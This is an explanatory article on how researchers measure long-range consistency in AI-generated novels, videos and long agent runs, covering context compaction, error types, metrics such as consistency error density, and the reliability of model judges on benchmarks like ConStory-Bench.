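# Measuring long-range consistency in generated text, video and agent actions

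## What does it mean for a very long output to be consistent?

Long-range consistency is the agreement between a late part of an output and what the output, or the instructions behind it, established much earlier. Most output from generative AI systems used to be short, such as a paragraph, a picture or a clip of a few seconds. Language models now write novel-length stories, video models produce a minute or more of continuous footage, and agents (programs that repeatedly call a language model and carry out the actions it requests) work through tasks of hundreds or thousands of steps. At that length, a late part of the output can contradict an early one.

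*Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from fiction in which Elena has emerald green eyes in chapter 4 and deep brown eyes in chapter 8. Either chapter is fine on its own. The equivalent in a video is a woman whose face looks slightly different at the fiftieth second than it did at the fifth. An agent would be inconsistent if a user told it at the start that no purchase may exceed $500 and it placed an $800 order three hundred steps later.

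Nobody can see these faults from the late part alone. The two passages about Elena form a contradiction pair, which means they cannot both be true and the earlier one is taken as the reference.

### Quality, truth and legitimate change

A consistent output is not necessarily a good one. A video in which nothing moves keeps every face the same, so *Mode Seeking meets Mean Seeking for Fast Long Video Generation* (2026) uses a model judge instructed to give static videos a low score. (A model judge is a language or vision-language model that finds or scores errors in another model's output.) Similarly, a short, vague story contains few details to contradict. *MilliVid* (2026) therefore measures the consistency and visual quality of videos separately, and *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (Wan and Chen, 2026) does the same for the consistency and writing quality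 of stories.

Consistency is also different from truth about the world. If a novel establishes that its world has two moons, a later mention of a single moon is an error. In practice, the two can be hard to separate. One of the sample errors that Li and colleagues give is a veteran doctor who twice reads a patient's blood pressure off the display of a stethoscope. The two passages agree with each other, but they contradict medical fact, or perhaps the doctor's twenty years of experience, which is part of the story.

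Legitimate changes are harder to handle, such as a character aging, somebody opening a door, or a user raising the spending limit to $1,000. Later output should be compared with the early state as updated by these changes. An instrument that only compares early output with late output will count a planned haircut as an error. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not separate surprise endings and deliberately delayed information from real mistakes. A mystery with many twists could therefore score worse than a predictable story written with the same care.

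### A limited view of what came before

These systems build a long output piece by piece, and each piece depends on a limited view of the earlier ones. For a language model, the limit is the context window, the amount of material the model can read at once. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory. The company's current models have windows of up to a million tokens (words or fragments of words), and a single request can generate at most 128,000 of those. According to the same page, accuracy and recall get worse as the window fills.

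When an agent's record outgrows the context window, the usual remedy is compaction, which replaces earlier material with a shorter summary so that work can continue. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which user messages, model responses and tool results accumulate until they pass a threshold, such as 95% of the window. A model then writes a summary, which the agent sends in place of the record from then on. The next compaction works on text that already contains the previous summary. The full transcript may still be on disk, but going back to it each time is expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues estimate that condensing 800,000 tokens to 100,000 with one of Anthropic's top models costs about $13 and takes 26 minutes for a single query.

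*Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) reports that summarising removes 90–99% of the tokens in an agent's history, with no guarantee that two runs keep the same information. The summariser also has to choose what to keep before anyone knows what will matter. *KVMem* (2026) argues that a model given only the summary can't recover what was left out, however capable it is. For example, if two histories differ only in whether the user set a spending limit of $500 or $5,000, and the summary omits the limit, both are reduced to the same text. The model can't tell from this text which limit applies, so the agent needs a way to get back to the original history.

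The same problem arises in story writing when a system works chapter by chapter from an outline and a rolling summary. Wan and Chen observe that each rewrite of the summary can drop a detail that a later chapter needs, or silently change an exact fact. Video models work from even less of their earlier output. Base models typically produce clips of 5–10 seconds, according to *Towards Error-Free Long Video Generation* (2026), and longer footage comes from extending those clips. *LongLive-RAG* (2026) explains that once the recent footage contains errors of appearance, the model has only that degraded footage as a reference for what it generates next.

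### Why reading a long text is easier than writing one

Larger context windows may not be enough to keep long outputs consistent. A model that can answer questions about a 300-page novel may still contradict itself when writing one.

A model that can answer a question about Elena's eye colour may still get it wrong when writing chapter 8. The question identifies the fact to look for, but while writing the chapter the model has to recall the eye colour without being asked about it, along with every other fact the new passage might contradict. The number of possible contradictions also grows faster than the text. If any two facts could conflict, 100 facts make 4,950 pairs and 1,000 facts make 499,500.

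Experiments also provide evidence that finding a fact and using it are different abilities. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) padded short problems with irrelevant text and asked models to recite each problem and, separately, to solve it. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems exactly at 30,000 tokens, yet its accuracy in solving them fell by 24.2% compared with the short versions. The models tested are now old, and some of the larger ones lost little or no accuracy on several tasks, so the size of the drop is not a guide to current systems.

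The more recent *Staying on Task* (Willette, Puvvada and Ginsburg, 2026) makes the output long as well. It gave models long lists of easy jobs, such as adding a few numbers or sorting a few identifiers, and required an answer for every line. Averaged over seven open-weight models, accuracy fell by 62.8% in relative terms as input and output together grew from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. The best model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, went from 91% of records correct to 55%, and at the longest setting it completed only 41 of 240 documents without an error. On the sorting task, the models often sorted the wrong identifiers correctly, so they were still doing the right operation but had lost their place in the list. Willette and colleagues turned step-by-step reasoning off, or as low as it would go, and left out closed models, many of which declined the task or stopped early. The result therefore shows what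 can go wrong, but is weaker evidence of how often the strongest systems fail.

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that in creative writing, as in many other fields, checking is easier than producing, so a model can recognize a better text than it can write in a single try. If so, a model judge may catch mistakes that an equally strong model makes when writing. Researchers have to measure how many it catches.

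### Contradiction, drift, sudden change and omission

Long outputs fail in four main ways. Contradiction is the plainest: Elena's eyes, or the $800 order.

Drift is a gradual departure from an established identity, fact, goal or rule as the output grows. In a generated video, for example, a character's face can change so slowly that each second looks like the one before it, and a viewer would notice the change only by comparing frames that are far apart. When an agent departs over time from the objective it was given, researchers call this goal drift.

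Some changes are sudden, as when a car appears in the middle of the road, a dog vanishes or a cup becomes a bowl from one moment to the next, while drift is gradual. To separate the two, Zhang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *Towards Subject Consistency over Dynamic Subject Sets in Video Generation*, built artificial videos of moving shapes. In some, a shape turned into a star for eight frames (half a second) and then turned back. In others, a circle slowly became a triangle and stayed one. Measures that compare how an object first looked with how it looks later barely detected the brief disruptions, and measures of moment-to-moment change barely detected the slow ones. The two can also have different causes. *Goodbye Drift* (2026) traces gradual error to appearance that passes from one chunk of video to the next, and sudden jumps to the loss of the system's memory of earlier scenes.

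Omission is the failure to do something that an earlier part of the output called for. For example, a detective finds a locked box in chapter 2 and the story never mentions it again, or an agent that should send a report every Friday stops after the third week. Omissions are hard to measure because there is no faulty passage to quote and the evaluator has to know what should have happened and by when. Li and colleagues include abandoned plot elements among their error types. Wan and Chen address omissions during writing, with a system that keeps a list of open promises and crosses each one off when a chapter fulfils it.

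These categories overlap. If compaction drops the spending limit from the agent's notes, the $800 order that follows is a contradiction caused by an omission.

### Turning failures into scores

The most direct score is the number of errors per unit of length. For stories, the standard version is consistency error density (CED), the number of reported consistency errors per 10,000 words. Three reported errors in a 6,000-word story give a CED of 5. Because only reported errors count, a story scores better when the judge misses an error.

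Another approach measures how similar later output is to an early reference. A model turns two images or texts into vectors, and their embedding similarity is how close those vectors are, usually measured by the cosine of the angle between them. This suits video because a face can be slightly wrong, whereas a sentence about eye colour is either right or wrong. Some tests choose when to compare by forcing a revisit, in which the camera leaves a room and returns, and the evaluator checks whether the room is the same.

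A survival rate is the share of runs with no detected violation up to a given point. If 40 of 50 agent runs are clean through step 100 and 25 are clean through step 500, the survival rate is 80% at step 100 and 50% at step 500. Anything that happens after a run's first detected violation doesn't affect the rate.

Which of two models is more consistent can depend on whether one measures how often errors occur or what share of subjects have any error. In the 60-second videos that Zhang and colleagues tested, 46% of the subjects generated by the model LongLive changed suddenly at least once, compared with 29% for the model Helios. Yet LongLive had fewer sudden changes per 100 seconds of tracked subjects, 8.4 compared with 9.1. This can happen when subjects stay on screen longer, or when sudden changes are spread over many subjects instead of concentrated in a few.

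Finally, one can judge consistency by the final outcome and ignore individual errors. *CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) took 200 tasks that an agent had solved three times out of three, interrupted each one partway, had a model compact the history to about a tenth of its length, and let the agent continue. The agent then succeeded 56.7% of the time on average across twelve summarising models, and 68.5% with the best of them. Some of the failures may be due to the step limit, because the agent got only as many further steps as the original run had needed. An agent can also pass such a test while remembering very little. On coding tasks interrupted three quarters of the way through, the agent succeeded 86.1% of the time with a summary, but it still succeeded 71.9% of the time with neither history nor summary, by continuing from the half-finished code. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen,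 Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long-running agents, concludes that a single pass-or-fail result becomes less informative as tasks get longer.

A score based on detected errors depends on the detector. Researchers test detectors with injected errors, which they plant in an output so that they can count how many are found and missed. Suppose a story contains 20 planted contradictions and a judge reports 12 errors, 9 of which were planted. Precision, the share of reported errors that are real, is 9 out of 12, or 75%. Recall, the share of real errors that the judge reports, is 9 out of 20, or 45%. Without knowing which errors were planted, a reader would not know that the judge had missed 11 contradictions. However, the three "false" reports might be real mistakes that the writing model made on its own, and planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones. Low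 recall still allows a fair comparison between two systems if it is equally low for both, but not if it changes with the length or style of the output.

### How long is long?

The horizon of a test is the length over which it checks consistency, in words, seconds, turns or steps. Converting horizons into time shows how much they differ between media. At 150 words a minute, a 10,000-word story takes a little over an hour to read aloud, and a 100,000-word novel, the longest that Wan and Chen tested, takes about 11 hours. *Shifting Long-Context LLMs Research from Input to Output* (2025) equates 4,000 tokens with roughly 2,600 words. At that rate, the 128,000 tokens that an Anthropic model can write in one request are about 83,000 words, which take about nine hours to read aloud.

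Video tests are far shorter than story tests. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) found in *LongAV-Compass* that existing benchmarks mostly use clips of 5–10 seconds, and built their own around videos of about a minute. *Semantically Aligned KV Cache Compression for Efficient Agentic Autoregressive Video Generation* (2026) evaluates long videos at 30 and 60 seconds. *Long-Horizon Streaming Video Generation via Hybrid Attention with Decoupled Distillation* (2026) shows ten-minute videos as examples, but its benchmark scores come from clips of 5 and 30 seconds. A "long" video test covers less than a six-hundredth of the running time of a long story test. Running time is a crude measure, though, because a minute of video at 16 frames a second contains 960 pictures, and any of them can be wrong in several places at once.

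Agent horizons are measured in turns or steps, which don't convert to hours at a fixed rate, since one step may be a quick file read and the next a test suite that runs all night.

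## How are contradictions found in a long generated story?

The usual method is to have a model act as a judge and report passages that conflict. ConStory-Bench, which Li and colleagues released in March 2026, uses this method. It has 2,000 prompts, each for a story of 8,000–10,000 words. Li and colleagues took stories from seven public collections and had o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, turn each one into a prompt.

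The prompts cover four tasks. In generation (751 prompts), the model gets only a premise, such as one about a dog that has lived on table scraps and now needs a strict diet. In continuation (432), it extends an opening. In expansion (422), it develops a plot outline into a story, and in completion (395), it gets a beginning and an ending and writes what happens in between.

A checker then looks for errors in five categories, with 19 subtypes between them:

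| Category | Subtypes |
|---|---|
| Timeline and plot | Absolute time, duration, simultaneity, effects without causes, broken causal logic, abandoned plot elements |
| Characterization | Memory, knowledge, fluctuating skills, forgotten abilities |
| World-building | Core rules, social norms, geography |
| Factual detail | Appearance, names, quantities |
| Narrative style | Perspective, tone, style shifts |

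### From a suspicious sentence to a reported error

In one story, the eyes of the twins Dorian and Kael change colour. The checker, which also runs on o4-mini, finds and reports errors in the text in four stages.

The checker first scans the story separately for each category, using a list of things to look for. The list for factual detail includes eye colour, so the checker extracts a sentence from paragraph 6, where Dorian's eyes are blue, and one from paragraph 17, where the twins have "matching emerald eyes". It then compares the extracted passages in pairs and labels each pair consistent or contradictory. This pair is contradictory, although the checker has to work out that the twins are Dorian and Kael. For each contradiction, it records both quotations, their locations, why they conflict and the error's subtype (here, appearance). Finally, it puts these records in a structured report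 so that a program can count the contradictions.

The stages may be less separate in practice, because the published instructions require the model to give the suspicious sentence, the conflicting sentence and the explanation in a single reply.

The checker's report quotes both passages, so readers can judge for themselves whether they conflict. Li and colleagues chose five detections to illustrate the checker's work, and three of them look doubtful on the quoted words alone. In one, a hitchhiker has been on the road since "a full decade before the millennium turned" and later tells someone it has been "about six years". The checker treated the first statement as a claim to have hitchhiked for ten years, but it only gives a starting date of about 1990, so six years would be right if the conversation takes place in 1996. In another, an opera house is a ruin in one paragraph and full of life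 in a later one, but the later one begins "It happened on a night when", which sounds like a flashback. The third is a supposed shift from third person to first person, but the "third-person" sentence describes a cabin and a friend's grief, which a first-person narrator could also describe. The rest of each story might show that the checker was right.

### Two scores that can disagree

As a formula, the CED of a story with *e* reported errors and *w* words is

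CED = *e* / (*w* / 10,000).

A model's CED is the average over its stories, so a short story has as much weight as a long one. A single error in an 800-word story counts as 12.5 errors per 10,000 words. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.37 errors and 8,929 words per story, or 0.41 errors per 10,000 words, yet its CED is 0.520. A few very short outputs with errors would explain the difference.

CED has two weaknesses as a way of comparing models. Some prompts are harder than others, and a model that writes very little can get a perfect score. Li and colleagues therefore add a second measure, Group Relative Rank (GRR). It starts from a score that rewards length:

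*Q* = *w* / (1 + *e*).

For each prompt, they rank all the models by *Q*. A model's GRR is its average rank, so lower is better.

The two measures can rank the same stories differently. A 9,000-word story with one error has a CED of 1.11 and a *Q* of 4,500, while a 1,200-word story with no errors has a CED of 0 and a *Q* of 1,200. The short story is better by CED, but the long one is better by *Q*. Even with six errors, the long story would have the higher *Q*, at 1,286. It's reasonable to penalize a model for writing 1,200 words when the prompt asked for at least 8,000, but this makes GRR partly a measure of whether the model wrote enough.

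### What the models scored

These are some of the main results:

| Model | CED | GRR | Average words | Errors per story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (reasoning) | 0.113 | 3.05 | 9,050 | 0.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.305 | 7.79 | 5,584 | 0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.520 | 4.90 | 8,929 | 0.37 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.528 | 8.45 | 4,949 | 0.18 |
| LongWriter-Zero | 0.669 | 5.45 | 13,393 | 0.53 |
| Grok 4 | 0.670 | 13.38 | 2,765 | 0.19 |
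| GPT-4o | 0.711 | 17.59 | 1,241 | 0.09 |

GPT-5 is best on both measures. The checker reports 0.09 errors per story for it, or about one error every eleven stories (100,000 words). GPT-4o has as few errors per story, but its stories are only a seventh as long. LongWriter-Zero (a model trained to write long texts) and Grok 4 have nearly the same CED but very different ranks, because one writes almost five times as much as the other.

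The published figures are not entirely consistent. In the running text, Li and colleagues report a GRR of 2.80 for GPT-5 and 4.54 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their breakdown by task lists Gemini 2.5 Pro with a CED of 0.302 and an average of 5,091 words, and lists the 0.305 under the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. These discrepancies don't change which model ranks first. In the same breakdown, most models make more errors when they start from only a premise than in the other three tasks, though GPT-5 did worst at completion.

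All of these models are from 2025 or earlier, and Li and colleagues last updated their leaderboard on March 5, 2026. Two later papers have scores for newer models. *ConWriter* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that checks a story scene by scene as it writes, and compares it with several models writing stories directly. With the original o4-mini judge and a minimum length of 12,000 words, the CED for direct writing was 0.08 for GPT-5.4-nano, 0.20 for GPT-5, 0.33 for Qwen3.5-Plus and 0.66 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. There were only 20 prompts, so at these lengths the scores correspond to about 2, 5, 8 and 16 reported errors in total. A couple of errors more or fewer could change the order at the top.

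Wan and Chen got much higher numbers. They used 100 of the prompts, stories of about 10,000 words and a newer judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. According to them, the code released with ConStory-Bench counts the subtypes of contradiction that have at least one report, so three separate mistakes about people's appearance count as one error. They therefore report both the number of subtypes and the number of individual contradictions. When each model wrote the whole story in one go, GPT-5.6 Luna had 5.43 subtypes and 7.96 individual contradictions per 10,000 words, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 6.23 and 9.29.

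The same DeepSeek model scores 0.66 in one paper and at least 6.23 in the other. The prompts and lengths differ a little, but hardly enough to produce a ninefold gap. The more likely cause is the judge and its instructions. Wan and Chen have direct evidence that instructions matter. Theirs tell the judge to report only errors that appear after a marker in the text. They ran the judge on 20 stories without any marker, then again with every chapter marked. The second run produced nearly three times as many reports, and when they checked the reports by hand, the share that were real errors had barely changed. CEDs are therefore comparable only if they come from the same judge with the same instructions.

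### Do errors follow a pattern?

Li and colleagues also looked at when errors occur and drew conclusions about length, position, uncertainty and co-occurrence. Some of these conclusions are stronger than the data support.

They find that the number of errors grows roughly in proportion to the number of words. The score divides errors by length, which is only fair if a story twice as long has about twice as many errors. For the two models they show, the correlation between length and errors is 0.973 (DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp) and 0.478 (Claude Sonnet 4.5). A straight line would therefore account for 95% of the variation in error counts for DeepSeek but only 23% for Claude (the squares of the correlations), so most of the variation for Claude comes from something other than length.

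The scores in *ConWriter* don't show a clear trend with length either. As the minimum length rose from 3,000 to 6,000 to 12,000 words, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's CED went from 1.07 to 0.64 to 0.66, and Qwen3.5-Plus's went from 0.17 to 0.41 to 0.33. With 20 stories at each length, both patterns could be noise. Far beyond 10,000 words, the judge may also list fewer contradictions than it could.

Li and colleagues write that established facts cluster in the first 15–30% of a story and that contradictions mostly appear at 40–60%. Their averages for seven subtypes of contradiction only partly support this. Contradictions about absolute time appear on average 48.9% of the way through and those about quantities at 40.6%, but the other five averages are below 40%, including 12.2% for confusions of perspective.

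A simpler reason to expect contradictions late in a story is that each must come after the fact it contradicts. If two points were picked at random in each story, the earlier would fall on average a third of the way through and the later two thirds. The reported contradictions come early compared with this. Stories may introduce most of their facts at the start, or the judge may miss more contradictions in the later parts. The averages can't distinguish between these explanations, and they give no reason to think that contradictions are especially likely in the middle of a story.

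The checker evidently did not always put the earlier passage first, even though the method treats the earlier passage as the reference. For geographical errors, the fact appears on average 20.4% of the way through the story and the contradiction 39.2%, a difference of 18.8 points, but the average distance between them is 31.0 points. Both can only be true if the "contradiction" often comes before the "fact". In GPT-5's stories, violations of the world's core rules appear on average slightly earlier than the rules they violate. These ordering errors don't affect CED, but they undermine the analysis of positions. Wan and Chen later instructed their judge to swap the two quotations when they were in the wrong order.

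The finding on uncertainty concerns entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its bets on the next token. If *p* is the probability of each candidate, the entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*.

Entropy is zero when the model puts all the probability on one token and one bit when it splits the probability equally between two. In stories by two small open models, passages with errors had average entropy 12% and 19% higher than the stories as a whole. Li and colleagues conclude that the model "does not err unknowingly", and suggest using high entropy as a warning to stop and check.

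The comparison doesn't fully support that conclusion. When a story first describes Elena's eyes, green, brown and blue are all reasonable choices, so entropy is high even though nothing is wrong. Sentences with names, numbers and descriptions may have high entropy in general, and they are also where factual errors can occur. It would be better to compare wrong statements with correct ones of the same kind. Evaluating a warning system also requires knowing how many false alarms it raises, which an average doesn't show.

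*ConWriter* includes an uncertainty monitor of this kind. Without it, the CED of stories by DeepSeek-V4-Flash rose from 0.13 to 0.55. This gives the idea some support, but the stories also became twice as long, and the monitor uses word variety and punctuation density instead when token probabilities are unavailable.

Stories with more factual errors also tend to have more errors of characterization (a correlation of 0.30), world-building (0.26) and timeline (0.18). Style errors are nearly unrelated to the rest. Li and colleagues think the related categories probably share an underlying cause. But their checker, o4-mini, searches for each category separately and can report the same mistake several times. When Wan and Chen planted a single contradiction in a story, a different judge assigned it to about four subtypes on average. If o4-mini does something similar, some of the correlation comes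 from counting the same error in several categories. Length could also contribute, since a longer story has more room for errors of every kind.

### How many errors does the checker miss?

To test the checker, Li and colleagues had a Qwen model write 200 stories with 1,000 injected errors, 200 in each of five categories. The checker made 622 reports, of which 550 matched an injected error, for a precision of 0.884 and a recall of 0.550. It found 35% of the style errors and 57–63% of the errors in each of the other categories.

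If these rates held for ordinary stories, the true number of errors would be about 60% higher than the reported number. Of every 100 reported errors, 88 would be real. Those 88 would be 55% of all the errors in the stories, so the total would be about 160. GPT-5's CED would rise from 0.113 to 0.18.

But there is little reason to expect the checker's precision to hold outside the test. The test stories had five injected errors each, whereas the checker reports only one error in every eleven stories by GPT-5. Precision falls when real errors are rare, because false alarms make up a larger share of the reports. In the test, 72 reports, or 0.36 per story, matched no injected error. If the checker raised false alarms at that rate in stories with an average of 0.2 real errors, it would find 0.11 real errors per story and its precision would be 23%.

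Its false alarm rate on GPT-5's stories must be lower than this, since its reports total only 0.09 per story, and some of the 72 may have been real mistakes. But the test doesn't show whether most of the 0.09 are real. Recall may also differ for natural errors. The true error rate could therefore be well above the reported one, as Wan and Chen's far higher counts would suggest, or it could be lower.

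Li and colleagues also gave the 200 stories to two professional writers of web novels. According to the paper's text, the writers found only 171 of the 1,000 errors, a recall of 0.171, but their average recall in the detailed results is 0.139. Li and colleagues conclude that automatic checking is more comprehensive and reliable than human reading.

The conditions make this a weak test of human readers. The writers earned $1 per story and finished all 200 in two days. Someone who reads 100 stories in a ten-hour day has six minutes to read each one, copy out both conflicting passages, classify the error and explain it. o4-mini beat professionals who were working in a great hurry, which is little evidence of how it would compare with an editor who spends a day on a manuscript and keeps notes.

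Over half of the writers' reports about timelines matched no injected error, so they counted as false alarms, though some could be real problems.

### Models and people as readers

Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, made a fairer comparison, though with much shorter texts. They studied plot holes, defining a statement in a story as a continuity error if everything else that is true in the story implies that it is false. Readers may also use common sense to work this out, since stories leave much unsaid.

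In one benchmark, a model creates plot holes by taking a fact from the first act of a human-written story and rewriting the story as if that fact were false. The original first act is then joined to the rewritten second and third acts. At least three people checked each result, and about 70% passed, leaving 207 flawed stories. The benchmark mixes these with 207 unaltered originals, so a reader who flags every story scores no better than one who flags none.

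Nine English majors read a sample of 50 stories, with three readings of each. They correctly judged whether a story contained an error 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also got 76%. When the students reported an error, they were right more often than the best models, but they also missed more errors, mostly by overlooking details.

The stories in this test averaged 731 words. In a second set, which averaged 2,703 words, the best model (OpenAI's o1) scored 61%. When models also had to point to the conflicting sentences, o1 scored 0.53, while answering "no error" every time would have scored 0.51. Giving models more time to reason mostly didn't help. These models are old and current ones are probably better, but ConStory-Bench stories are more than three times as long as those in the second set.

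The models wrongly flagged bluffs, characters who were only pretending to be nice, and magic in fairy tales as inconsistencies. They also miscounted the characters who were still alive. In one story, a character vows not to try any suit more than once, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrongly flagged a contradiction when he tried on several different suits.

Ahuja and colleagues also tested a simple program that checks every pair of sentences for a contradiction. It did barely better than chance and almost never picked the right sentences, because two sentences that conflict in isolation are often compatible in context. Any checker that extracts passages and compares them in pairs could make the same mistake, which would explain the doubtful opera house example.

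The best detector was then run on stories written by models. It reported errors in 27% of the modern retellings of classic tales by Claude 3.5 Haiku and in 53% of those by GPT-4o-mini. Some of these errors were real. For example, in one summary by Claude 3.5 Haiku, a dragon is in a year-long sleep and then chases a prince, because the summary left out the part where the dragon's brothers wake it.

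The detector also reported errors in 14% of the original tales, and in 31% of a longer set of originals used for summaries. Whether these are false alarms or plot holes already in the stories, they provide a baseline for human writing. ConStory-Bench has no such baseline, so we don't know whether a CED of 0.113 is better or worse than a published short story would get from the same judge.

### Contradictions that belong in the story

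Some conflicting passages are intentional. For example, a murderer may claim never to have met the victim, or a narrator may describe a happy marriage and then let slip in chapter 9 that his wife left years ago.

The instructions for ConStory-Bench's checker could lead it to report intentional inconsistencies as errors. Their example of a memory error is a character who says he has never seen a woman, although he spent time with her in an earlier chapter. In a detective story, his denial would be a clue. Their example of inconsistent tone is a solemn funeral at which somebody slips on a banana peel, which would fit in many comedies.

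In principle, the definition that Ahuja and colleagues use can deal with lies, because it concerns what is true in the story and a lie is not. But it is hard to decide which statements are true, especially when the only source is an unreliable narrator. A checker could start by recording who made each claim, so that "he says he never met her" and "he met her" aren't treated as a contradiction. It would also have to read the whole story before judging anything, because the last chapter may explain an apparent contradiction.

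Other contradictions are genuine mistakes that do little harm. Watson's war wound is in his shoulder in one Sherlock Holmes story and in his leg in another. The philosopher David Lewis, whom Ahuja and colleagues cite, suggested working out what is true in such a story by considering corrected versions that stay close to the original. In every reasonable correction Watson has a single wound, and hardly anything in the plot depends on where it is. CED gives this error the same weight as one that makes the solution to the mystery impossible. Some stories are deliberately illogical, and no corrected version of them would be the same story.

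Neither benchmark measures how often a checker mistakes a deliberate contradiction for an error. One could measure this with published mysteries and novels with unreliable narrators, by listing the contradictions the author intended and counting how many the checker reports as errors.

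## What changes when the story is as long as a novel?

A novel can easily be ten times as long as a ConStory-Bench story. CED divides reported errors by words, so it compares the two fairly only if the judge finds the same share of errors in both. Wan and Chen found signs that this share drops sharply as stories get longer.

They gave a judge complete stories that an early version of their writing system had produced from 20 prompts:

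| Target length (words) | Reported contradictions per story | Per 10,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 3.7 | 1.78 |
| 50,000 | 6.8 | 1.32 |
| 100,000 | 9.3 | 0.91 |

On these figures, the longest stories are about twice as consistent per word as the shortest, since reported contradictions grew only two and a half times while length grew fivefold. At the rate of the 20,000-word stories, a 100,000-word story would have about 18 contradictions, but the judge reported half as many. The increase from 20,000 to 50,000 words added 3.1 reports, or about one for every extra 10,000 words. The next 50,000 words added 2.5, or one for every 20,000.

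Wan and Chen attribute this result to the judge, which they think cannot list every contradiction in so long a text, although the system may have written more carefully in longer books. Their later measurements support their explanation. When they asked for errors in only the last four chapters of 100,000-word novels, the judge reported about seven per 10,000 words, nearly as many as it had previously found in entire novels. The comparison is rough because they had changed the writing system and the judge's instructions in the meantime.

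The counting rule adds to the problem. ConStory-Bench's code counts the subtypes of error in a story, not individual errors, so it can record at most 19 errors per story. The maximum is therefore 19 errors per 10,000 words in a 10,000-word story but only 1.9 in a 100,000-word story. By this count, error density fell by about 40% from 20,000 to 50,000 words and by about 40% again from 50,000 to 100,000.

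### Scoring only the last chapters

The remedy is to have the judge look for errors in the same amount of text at every story length. Wan and Chen first select the final chapters that total about 10,000 words. These are all 10 chapters of a 10,000-word story, usually the last 7 of 15 at 20,000 words, the last 5 of 25 at 50,000 and the last 4 of 40 at 100,000.

They insert a marker before these chapters and give the judge the whole story, once for each of the five error categories. The judge may report a contradiction only if the later of the two conflicting passages comes after the marker, and it must quote that passage word for word. The earlier passage can be anywhere in the story. The score is the number of reports per 10,000 words after the marker.

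Suppose chapter 3 of a 40-chapter novel gives Daniel's birthday as March 14. The method counts an error if chapter 38 gives it as October 17, but not if chapter 20 does, because chapter 20 comes before the marker. It therefore samples only the errors in the ending and assumes that the ending is typical. The ending may have more errors than the rest of the book, because final chapters resolve plotlines from throughout the novel, which leaves more room for contradictions.

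The shortest stories are also not quite comparable with the rest. At 10,000 words, the judge scores the whole story, including opening chapters that have almost nothing before them to contradict. At 20,000 words, every scored passage follows about 10,000 words or more. The score would probably rise somewhat between these two lengths even if the writing were equally careful.

The rule about the marker doesn't apply to abandoned plot elements. The judge looks for them in the whole story, but the score still divides their total by the number of words in the last chapters, so they count for more in longer books. In one set of stories, their share of all reports grew from 15% at 10,000 words to 26% at 100,000.

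### Can the judge remember the first chapter?

The judge still has to compare the last chapters with up to 90,000 words of earlier text. If it lost track of the beginning, long novels would again look better than they are. Wan and Chen tested this by planting one pair of conflicting statements in each of 120 stories, 30 at each length. They also planted pairs that didn't conflict in 24 more stories as controls.

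The second statement was always in the scored chapters. The first was either just before them, halfway through the earlier text, or in the opening chapter, so the two were up to about 101,000 words apart. Each pair contained a marker that appeared nowhere else in the story, so a program could tell from the judge's quotations whether the judge had found the pair.

The judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, found all 120 contradictions and put 119 in the right category. The one exception was in a 10,000-word story. In an earlier trial, a weaker judge found 93% of the contradictions in stories of 10,000–20,000 words but only 53% in stories of 50,000–100,000 words. With that judge, a system that made errors at a constant rate would have appeared to have an error rate over 40% lower in the longer stories.

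The better judge also flagged many of the harmless controls. It reported 6 of the 24 harmless pairs as the type of contradiction they imitated, and 19 of the 24 as an error of some type, mostly because the inserted sentences didn't match the surrounding style. A judge that flags four fifths of harmless insertions will probably flag the harmful ones too, so the fact that it reported all 120 real contradictions as some type of error tells us little. It is more informative to compare how often it reported the intended category or type, which it did for 99% of the real contradictions and 25% of the controls.

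The planted statements were also explicit and easy to notice. A real slip might be a passing remark that makes a character two years too old, and a judge could miss it however close together the conflicting passages are. The test shows that this judge can connect two obvious statements 100,000 words apart, but not what share of natural errors it finds.

### A rewritten summary or a structured record

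Wan and Chen used this method to compare two kinds of memory for a model that writes a novel chapter by chapter. In both cases the model sees the original prompt and the same fixed outline, but none of the earlier chapters.

The first system, RollSum, gives the model a summary of the story so far, which the model rewrites after every chapter. The second, NSTAgent, keeps a structured record: a description of each character's current situation, a list of past events, and a list of the story's unfulfilled promises, such as unanswered questions. After each chapter, the model updates the descriptions of characters who have changed, adds new events and promises, and removes the promises it has fulfilled. It can also search and reread earlier chapters and correct mistakes in them.

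The model wrote from 100 prompts at each length up to 50,000 words and from 50 prompts at 100,000. These are the contradictions reported per 10,000 words:

| Target length (words) | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, summary | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, record | GPT-5.6 Luna, summary | GPT-5.6 Luna, record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9.17 | 6.39 | 6.65 | 6.83 |
| 20,000 | 10.92 | 8.35 | 8.97 | 7.70 |
| 50,000 | 11.46 | 8.91 | 9.10 | 7.69 |
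| 100,000 | 11.82 | 7.24 | 9.37 | 7.22 |

At 100,000 words, the record reduces reported contradictions by 39% for DeepSeek and 23% for Luna. It makes no difference for Luna at 10,000 words, perhaps because a strong model can fit everything important about a short story into a summary.

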